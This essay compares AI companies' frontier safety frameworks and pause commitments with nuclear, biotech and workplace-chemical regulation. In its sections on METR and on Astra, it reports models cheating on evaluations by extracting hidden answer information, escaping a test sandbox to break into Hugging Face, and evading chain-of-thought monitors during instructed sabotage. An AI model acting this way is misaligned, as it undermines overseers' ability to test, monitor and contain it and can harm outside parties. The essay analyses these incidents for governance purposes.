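People without any access can still grade the policies that companies publish. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, with results from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the twelve policies would still have scored only 52%, largely because almost none of the policies set numerical limits on risk or required a systematic search for unknown dangers. Several of the policies have changed since.

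Whether companies keep their promises is harder to grade. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on a related set of promises to the US government, giving points for publicly disclosed behavior. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero may mean that a company had poor security or that it published nothing about good security. This method can't distinguish the two, though an on-site inspector could.

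### What an outside evaluator still can't do

Frontier AI has moved well beyond pure self-reporting. At Anthropic, an outside evaluator's daily access may now be close to that of a resident inspector at a nuclear plant, but the evaluator's legal position is very different. Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, whereas a plant owner can't remove the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors. Even a government body such as AISI tests models because developers agree to let it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the new security terms that Anthropic itself set when it resumed outside testing of its models' hacking abilities after a series of incidents.

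*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued before the arrangement began that METR would be no check at all, because it had too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and close social ties to people at AI companies. METR itself discloses those ties and its free use of AI companies' models. Gyges was right about staff and authority, but METR's record on independence is better than Gyges expected. METR published a finding that its host's safety argument was inadequate and told readers how much evidence the host had removed, which an evaluator that existed to reassure the public would be unlikely to do.

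Some of the limits are technical and would remain even if evaluators had a regulator's powers. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden information about the answers. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating, according to its summary (METR, 2026), which OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve. Evaluators also have to consider whether a model knows it is being tested, which isn't a concern for an inspector reading a reactor's pressure gauge.

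The biggest gap is that if METR concluded a model was too dangerous to release, it could publish that finding, but Anthropic could release the model anyway. A published warning can still matter. METR's November report prompted calls for new regulation, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement.

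## What makes development stop

METR's 2023 design addressed the problem that only the company can act on an evaluator's warning. Its pause trigger would commit the company to stopping before much money was at stake, and Hubinger's defence of scaling policies depends on that commitment. But earlier safety regimes also stopped work, and nuclear regulators wrote stricter triggers than any AI company has.

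### How recombinant DNA research and reactors stopped

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread the viral genes, so Berg put the experiment off. By 1973 other scientists had found a much easier way to splice DNA, and the US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a group on the risks. The group published a letter in *Science* in July 1974. Its eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the easier method.

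The Berg letter asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted that they had few data and were worried about a potential danger. They wanted the halt to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to keep the molecules from spreading. Researchers seem to have complied for the seven months until the Asilomar meeting, which replaced the halt with containment rules.

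Nobody had written down beforehand what would make recombinant DNA research stop. A few leading scientists used their judgement and asked for a pause on some experiments, and the field complied. Complying was easier than it would be in AI. The request covered every laboratory at once, so none lost ground to a rival by obeying. Most of the scientists also depended on public funders, who could have penalized defiance. And the scientists could continue other recombinant DNA work during the pause.

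The NRC had legal power to stop a reactor, and on March 13, 1979 it ordered the owners of five to shut them down. Engineers rechecking the pipes at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania had discovered that a computer program understated the force of an earthquake on them. Earthquakes shake a pipe in several directions, and the program added the resulting loads with their plus and minus signs, so that some canceled out. Loads of 10 and −8 came to only 2. But the peaks in different directions don't reliably cancel, so an accepted method squares the loads, adds them and takes the square root:

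√(10² + 8²) ≈ 12.8

The same firm had designed all five plants, and some of their safety systems relied on pipes that might have been too weak. The NRC required such systems to survive a severe earthquake and could no longer be confident that these would. The owners had to redo the calculations and strengthen the pipe supports where necessary, and the reactors restarted at different times over the following months.

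An official still had to decide that the error was serious enough to justify an immediate shutdown. But the safety standard already existed, the NRC lost no revenue by enforcing it, and the order specified what the owners had to do to restart.

American reactor licenses also contain pause triggers, called limiting conditions for operation, that need much less judgement because nobody has to work out how dangerous the plant has become. If an emergency diesel generator breaks down, for example, the operator typically must repair it within 72 hours or begin shutting the reactor down.

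Controlled use of asbestos had no comparable trigger that would have automatically ended mining or sales once disease reached a certain level. Governments ended both by banning asbestos.

Some earlier safety regimes also had pause triggers, but those in AI policies had a more unusual target. A limiting condition stops a single reactor, and the 1979 order left utilities free to run their other reactors and build more. METR's design would have stopped a company from developing its next product before that product had hurt anybody.

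### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. The policy grouped these procedures into numbered AI Safety Levels, which were stricter at each higher level. In the October 2024 version, the second, Anthropic made many of the requirements more flexible but kept its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

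The promise had some effect but did not cause a pause. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which included filters to block help with biological weapons. The company says it developed better filters because of the policy and could apply them at a reasonable cost. The higher levels were mostly undefined, but they seemed likely to require protection against attacks by governments.

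Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

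In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. The federal government had also shown little interest in AI safety. Some of the safeguards in the old policy might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which judged that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

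Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but decided this would defeat the levels' purpose. It replaced the general promise with narrower ones in an appendix on competitors. These narrower promises apply to "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic ties to its threshold for automated research.

Under the first, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of its own, Anthropic will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. The appendix also provides that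 if a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy cheaply, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

Suppose Anthropic and one careless rival are about to reach the threshold together. The first promise doesn't apply because the rival will soon have such a model, and the second doesn't apply because not every competitor is careful. Neither promise would require a delay, even though the danger could be very high. This follows from Anthropic's reasoning, since a pause by the more careful company would leave the careless one in the lead. But it means the promises cover only situations in which Anthropic would lose relatively little ground by stopping.

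Those situations may also be rare. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The appendix doesn't define "soon", but a rival three months behind would probably count.

On April 2, 2026, Anthropic added a sentence to the appendix in version 3.1 of its scaling policy, saying it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic called the version's changes mostly clarifications, which seems accurate here because it had always been free to pause. The sentence reassures readers that Anthropic hasn't ruled out a pause, but it doesn't specify a condition that would require one.

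### The argument over removing it

Critics argue that Anthropic gave up the most important part of its policy before having to honor it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers counted the change among the industry's retreats from its safety commitments. The old policy already had an exception in case rivals acted recklessly, so Anthropic could have kept the promise and openly used the exception if needed.

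In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind the change. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on others to adopt them. Amodei concedes that this works to some extent even for a company that isn't in front, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore causes two races, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence, and that the practices are still far from good enough to make this worthwhile. If he is right, Anthropic is partly responsible for the collective action problem.

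Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the new version. He had pushed for the change for about a year and defended it as an improvement rather than a regrettable necessity. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone, but said that producing a large voluntary pause had never been a core goal of scaling policies. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and he thought public embarrassment could create much of that urgency without a threat to halt training.

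Karnofsky's best argument is that Anthropic could describe its risks more candidly without an automatic pause. If it had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause that could have badly damaged the company, with little obvious benefit to the public. Karnofsky said this created enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He had felt that pressure, though he didn't think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

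He also doubted that a pause by one company would alert the world. Nine months after activating the third level of safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He thought a company that paused without such evidence would mostly look as though it was raising a false alarm. He allowed that a pause to sound the alarm might one day be the best option, but he didn't want Anthropic to commit to it in advance.

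The argument about honesty is right that the 2023 design had a real defect, because a severe trigger gives a company a strong reason to find that it hasn't met the condition. But this is more a reason not to let the company decide than a reason not to have a trigger. The owners of the five reactors had just as strong a reason to find their pipes safe, but the NRC made the decision. Anthropic removed the penalty and kept control of the decision. This may well make its reports more honest, but an alarming report doesn't require any action.

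The remaining promises could still be expensive. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* imagines Anthropic with a two-month lead and evidence that its most advanced model isn't safe. The appendix then requires a delay, and the company loses perhaps $2 billion of its value a day, or about $120 billion over the two months. The essay suggests that under that pressure, Anthropic would probably try the cheapest fixes before stopping any training runs. The figures are guesses, and a two-month lead might be too short for the promise to apply. But even a company that meant to keep the promise would have a strong incentive to do so as cheaply as possible.

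### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI kept a pause trigger in its 2025 framework, which required it to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. Unlike in Anthropic's appendix, the requirement didn't depend on how far ahead the company was.

The trigger first took effect on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra and paused some of the work on it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at this point, while Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a requirement to slow it. OpenAI's actions were closer to slowing. On August 18 it said that some of Astra's training and testing already met the new requirements, though a significant amount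 of work remained paused. A strict reader could object that development never fully halted, but OpenAI could answer that it hadn't yet confirmed the rating.

The better-known two-week pause had a different cause. During a test in July, OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. According to Fortune, the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its September account, OpenAI said the two-week pause followed the incident and was meant to make its training systems more secure.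 Most likely, managers ordered that pause because of an accident, and the written trigger led to further restrictions once they had doubts about Astra.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. It resumed the run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1.

One of the new rules resembles a reactor's limiting conditions. If OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The pause applies to a single training run or test, not the development of a model, but people have to justify continuing rather than stopping. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20%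 to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after confirming the Critical rating and 27 days after first raising the possibility. Critical is the highest level in the framework, so there was no higher level that could have barred the release. The rating requires stronger safeguards, and OpenAI decided that it had met this requirement. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

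There was evidence on both sides of that decision. OpenAI simulated the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach them in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards weren't in force, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the monitors. OpenAI had said that monitoring was one of the three safeguards it relied on. An outside regulator might have accepted that weakness because Astra misbehaved less often, or might have wanted OpenAI to fix it first.

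Astra is also relevant to Karnofsky's defence. He had predicted that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. Four weeks of partial restrictions may not count as significant. But OpenAI did give its own model the worst possible rating even though that rating led to restrictions, so a company can sometimes assess its model honestly despite a trigger. It probably helped that OpenAI could meet the trigger's requirements in weeks. Karnofsky thought that Anthropic's higher levels might have required a pause of years, and he argued that demands work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

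Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI's example at first. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also noted that neither company was stopping.

### The government's order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models 19 days later.

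This was the only one of the year's main stops imposed by an outside authority, and it affected models already in use. It shows that a government can take a frontier model off the market quickly, whatever the developer's own policy allows. In October the legal publication Lawfare described the administration's approach as a de facto licensing system, although the president's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

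The withdrawal was as legally binding as the 1979 reactor order, but it had a different basis. The NRC applied a safety rule that the owners knew in advance, identified an error in their calculations and told them how to correct it. Export controls mainly govern who may have a technology, and they set no general standard for how safe an AI model must be. A company can prepare for a known safety standard by improving its safeguards early, but it is much harder to prepare for an order that depends on officials' judgement at the time.

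### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) correctly reported a delay in training, but Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a pause in the model's release.

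The confusion probably arose because the essay also describes two other delays. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, delaying some launches. It also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. Johnson quotes both passages, and neither gives a length of six weeks.

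Anthropic chose to delay pretraining; no written trigger or outside authority forced it to. Amodei said the company had decided to hold itself to a higher standard and that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. The delay will end when Anthropic is satisfied with its progress, which may be after January. Anthropic said in version 3.1 that it would strongly consider this kind of voluntary pause, so removing the commitment did not end all restraint.

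Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay sets Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee could expose it. A third pointed to other sacrifices. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. METR's team inside Anthropic might be able to check whether the delay changed the company's plans. Even if the delay did change them, researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so starting a run six weeks late won't necessarily delay the model's abilities by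 six weeks.

Anthropic also began experimenting with a fixed waiting period. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at improving future ones. The wait gives staff time to look for dangerous behavior before a model can influence its successors. It probably won't slow research much, because Anthropic can keep using the previous model. But it applies whether or not anyone has found the model dangerous, which avoids the pressure that worried Karnofsky. Amodei said the period might grow longer, though Anthropic could also shorten or drop it.

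In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He wants the industry to slow down instead. One of his proposals is a law that would bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023, but it would also bind competitors. According to Johnson, Amodei suggested that a federal center could decide when a pause was warranted, which would take the decision away from the company that stands to lose from it.

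## Who can change the rules, and in which direction

The law that Amodei proposes would also differ from Anthropic's 2023 promise in that Anthropic couldn't repeal it. A company that writes its own rule can usually rewrite it. OpenAI (2023) called its first framework a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It doesn't have to warn anybody beforehand, invite objections or give reasons, though it usually gives them.

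### How nuclear rules change

American regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally have to publish a proposed rule change, give the public time to comment, and answer the significant comments when they issue the final version. Opponents can then sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency's reasoning is arbitrary. The same procedure applies to removing a rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that transport officials hadn't adequately explained why they had cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, and sent the decision back to them.

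The NRC has made it harder to tighten the rules for existing plants than to loosen them. Its backfit rule requires a safety gain to justify its cost when the NRC imposes changes to equipment, designs or procedures it has already accepted. The rule exempts changes needed to protect the public adequately or to comply with existing rules. Owners who have spent billions on an approved design have a fair claim to some stability. But when the NRC relaxes a requirement that goes beyond adequate protection, the plant's neighbors have no comparable protection beyond the agency's duty to give reasons.

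After Fukushima, NRC staff recommended that 31 American reactors with containments similar to Fukushima's install filtered vents, which would trap radioactive material if operators had to release pressure. The staff conceded that the quantifiable benefits didn't cover the cost, and based their recommendation partly on benefits they couldn't quantify. In 2013 the Commission ordered sturdier vents without requiring filters, and in 2015 it ended work on a rule that might have required them.

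### The nuclear rewrite

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, with proposals due in nine months and final rules in eighteen. The following month he fired one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson. The order also told the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. If the model is right, operators have a reason to keep reducing exposure even below the legal limit. American rules have long required them to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA.

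*The Public Confidence Game*, an essay from the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, says several news outlets reported in January 2026 that the Department of Energy was abandoning ALARA. The institute also expected the department to raise the public exposure limit from 1 to 5 millisieverts a year for its pilot reactor program, and thought the NRC might follow. The department sets many of its safety requirements through internal orders, which it can change without public comment. Katy Huff, who ran the department's nuclear office under President Biden, objected to the lack of public and expert input and argued that changing the standards without new research would be political rather than scientific.

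The institute replied that keeping them would be just as political, because no study can detect the effect of such small doses. It also argued that the added risk would be small even if the model is right. Among 10,000 Americans, about 2,000 of whom will die of cancer anyway, it estimated one extra death if each received 1 millisievert and five if each received 5. But the limit is annual, so on the same assumption, 50 years of exposure would cause 50 extra deaths in the group at the old limit and 250 at the new one. The institute argued more convincingly that hardly anyone would receive that much, since it put the average dose near an operating plant at about a hundredth of a millisievert.

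The relaxation might therefore do little harm, and it could save lives if cheaper reactors replaced fossil fuels. Still, a president ordered regulators to reconsider the old limits even though they were legally binding. The law mainly lets opponents of an NRC change criticize a published proposal and challenge it in court.

That protection slows rule changes. The institute complains that the NRC's previous review of the radiation model took six years and changed no standard, and that its licensing framework for advanced reactors took almost seven. Anthropic, by contrast, published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026.

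### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

As of mid-November 2026, the latest version on Anthropic's list was 3.4, from July. The table sorts the main changes into looser and tighter. A change is looser if Anthropic could now proceed in some situation where the previous version would have required it to stop or do more, and tighter if the reverse is true.

| Version | Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
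|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Dropped the sixfold test buffer | Looser | Nobody could predict abilities precisely enough |
| 2.0 | Allowed six months between full tests instead of three | Looser | Frequent tests crowded out better ones |
| 2.0 | Made a model's ability to copy itself and survive alone a prompt for more testing, no longer an automatic trigger for safeguards | Looser | The original level didn't justify stronger safeguards |
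| 2.0 | Added a threshold for AI research | Tighter | Rapid progress could outrun testing |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programs | Tighter | To clarify when the third level of safeguards isn't enough |
| 2.1 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Abilities don't come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the security standard | Looser | Insider theft added little to the risk |
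| 3.0, February 2026 | Removed the general pause commitment | Looser | A lone pause could leave careless rivals ahead |
| 3.0 | Required Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals | Tighter | Openness and accountability |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Specified that "double the rate of progress" doesn't mean doubling researchers' productivity | Neutral | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter | None in the changelog |
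| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new weapons | Unclear | To match the threat better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated research | Looser | To capture only accelerating progress |
| 3.4 | Guaranteed the unredacted Risk Report to 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Looser | Some of the information is too sensitive |
| 3.4 | Required public reports to disclose redactions | Tighter | None, but it was already the practice |

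The sixfold buffer allowed for growth between tests. Anthropic tested its models whenever their effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. If a test showed that a dangerous ability was at least a sixfold increase away, it would still be at least a 1.5-fold increase away (6 ÷ 4) at the next test. Anthropic decided, probably rightly, that the science of testing couldn't support such a precise figure, and replaced the buffer with informal forecasts.

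Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance with the first policy and reported four lapses. One was that the latest tests had finished three days late, and another was that the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer. The new version dealt with these two lapses by doubling the time limit, from three months to six, and dropping the buffer. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting lapses that outsiders would probably never have discovered. Rushed tests may well have been worse, but a three-day delay didn't justify adding three months to the limit.

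Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard in the third level of safeguards. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick for defeating the filters than from theft. It also thought that few employees could steal a model. For models that can automate research, its current recommendations to the industry go much further in the opposite direction and include controls on every insider up to the chief executive.

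Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, makes clear that the threshold isn't met if AI's help only keeps progress at its earlier pace. Suppose AI once advanced by 10 units a year, would now advance by only 5 without help from AI because the easy discoveries have run out, and advances by 10 with that help. AI has doubled the pace, but this wouldn't meet the threshold because the pace is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace is weak evidence of that. The change took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic judged that it was still below the threshold. The threshold remained within reach, though, and by November Anthropic was telling investors that it had met the threshold or was about to.

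The trust's new powers are the clearest example of tightening, because executives can no longer refuse an outside review that the trust wants or choose a friendly reviewer on their own. Anthropic has also met a public goal without weakening it first. It had promised an automated system at least as good at getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outsiders in its bounty programs combined. By its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

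### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which replaced the one from December 2023, was stricter on misalignment because it called for safeguards against misaligned models used inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment, describes this change as welcome but the framework as a weak commitment, because the framework didn't specify how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards.

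OpenAI loosened other parts. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower category for further research, on the grounds that nobody can study them fully without classified information. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. It decided that persuasion didn't meet its five new criteria for tracked risks, which include that the harm must be severe and that it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

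OpenAI's 2023 framework rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with many kinds of persuasion but denied that this excuses the company. He seems right about the Critical level, because a model that persuasive could surely cause severe harm. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, so the two companies may have drawn opposite conclusions about the same hazard.

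The framework also specifies when OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition should prevent two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other in turn, since the less careful one can't use the other's safeguards to justify lowering its own. But the least careful developer could still lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

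OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical, but it didn't do so in time for Astra. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after the first warning about the model, it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It then rated and released Astra under the old version. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

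Under the old framework, a pause lasted only until OpenAI specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had left that step for later. It therefore kept its threshold unchanged and wrote the standard for passing it while Astra was waiting.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommended a level of security for each threshold and added an approach to models that deceive their developers. Both changes tightened the framework, although the company warned that one developer's security would be much less effective if others didn't match it. The September 2025 version added the manipulation threshold and extended safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

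### Learning, or moving the limit

Developers describe these revisions as learning. When Anthropic introduced version 3.0, it said that in two years it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. This is believable, since nobody in 2023 had run such a policy before. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on all its most capable models.

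The less charitable reading is that companies move a limit when it is about to constrain them. The timing gives this some support. Anthropic narrowed its insider rule on May 14, 2025, and on May 22 released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need the third level of safeguards. Anthropic was releasing a major model roughly every two months, so a random date had about a 13% chance of falling in the eight days before a release. That figure understates how suspicious the timing is, because the company changed the standard it was about to apply for the first time. Less than two months earlier, it had dropped its promise to define the next level's tests.

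But people often discover that a rule is badly written when they first try to follow it, so a company learning from experience would also make some of its changes at that point. Anthropic also applied the third level to Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed it, which a company trying only to avoid the burden of compliance wouldn't have done. It would help to know whether Anthropic's security already met the wider insider standard when it changed the rule. If so, the change made little practical difference and the stated reason is probably the real one. Otherwise, the change let Anthropic release the model on time without breaking its policy.

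Anthropic's changes mostly tightened its duties to report and to accept review, and mostly loosened the conditions it had to meet before going ahead. The thresholds it added in 2024 and 2025 were for abilities its models didn't yet have. Experience should sometimes show that an existing condition is too weak, but the changelog has few examples of that. This is the pattern one would expect if commercial pressure affected which lessons the company acted on, though it doesn't prove bad faith, because the 2023 conditions may have been too strict or too rigid to begin with.

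A waiting period would make the two explanations easier to tell apart. If Anthropic had been required to publish any loosening 60 days before it took effect, the insider change would have taken effect in mid-July 2025. The company would have had to meet the wider standard for Opus 4, delay the model, or admit that it was breaking its own policy. A waiting period would occasionally keep a bad rule in force for two months, but that delay seems minor compared with the NRC's six or seven years.

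Anthropic plans to publish a framework for the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The pretraining run it has delayed could start the same month. If the framework comes out first and sets a condition for starting the run, outsiders can check whether Anthropic meets the condition or changes it.

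## When industry standards become law

Writing a company's safety rules into law can stop the company from loosening them, but it can also make it impossible for others to tighten them. In 1971 the US government turned about 400 privately written limits on workplace chemicals into law, and most of them haven't changed since.

### Threshold limit values

The limits came from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), which has no formal ties to the government despite its name. Its first members were federal, state and local officials. Academics and industry consultants joined within a few years. From 1946, one of its committees published an annual list of threshold limit values (TLVs), which are recommended exposure limits for workplace air.

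The committee openly balanced health against cost. It also depended on companies for data, because government hygienists had few laboratories and little power to inspect factories. Herbert Stokinger, a government toxicologist, led the committee from 1962 to 1977. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017) reports that in 1956 he had called the limits "nothing but educated guesses".

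The guesses became law because Congress wanted protection quickly. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and gave it two years to adopt existing federal standards without asking for public comment. The 1968 TLVs qualified because the Labor Department already applied them to government contractors. According to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), Congress thought it essential to keep improving these first standards as knowledge grew.

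### Company influence on the limits

Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, reviewed ACGIH's published reasons for its limits on nearly 600 chemicals. They judged that unpublished information from companies had been important for 104 of them and the only basis for 15. They tried to get written copies of this information but found far fewer than half. Stokinger admitted that companies had passed on some of it by telephone.

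The committee's minutes also showed that it had asked company employees to draft the case for limits on their employers' products. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, counted more than 40 Dow Chemical products assigned to a Dow toxicologist and 20 DuPont products assigned to DuPont staff. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts official who left the committee in 1975, complained that industry representatives often recommended limits well above the levels their companies used in their plants.

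This is strong evidence that the process was bad, but weaker evidence about the limits that became law. The Dow and DuPont representatives joined the committee from 1970 onward, after it issued the 1968 list, and the published reasons that Castleman and Ziem examined dated from 1986. Dow had supplied data on several products in the 1960s, so companies had some earlier influence. But the American asbestos limit derived from the government's own 1938 study of textile mills and was still far too weak.

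A former chairman of the committee defended ACGIH's limits, saying that in more than 40 years there had been no serious health effects where employers kept exposures within them. That is hard to accept for asbestos. For other substances, Roach and Rappaport found in 1990 that some of the studies ACGIH cited described harm at or below its limits. In *Threshold limit values, permissible exposure limits, and feasibility* (1993), however, Rappaport credited ACGIH with formal procedures against conflicts of interest. Castleman and Ziem replied that members only had to raise a suspected conflict privately with the chair. They added that ACGIH had deleted its references to unpublished company data without reviewing the limits based on that data.

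A more modest defence is that rough limits are better than none, and the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Occupational Exposure Limits* (2011) says they have repeatedly proved useful. This defence is most plausible for chemicals that make people ill quickly, because people would soon notice a bad limit. OSHA acknowledges that its limits are based largely on such short-term effects and leave out newer research on long-term harm at lower doses.

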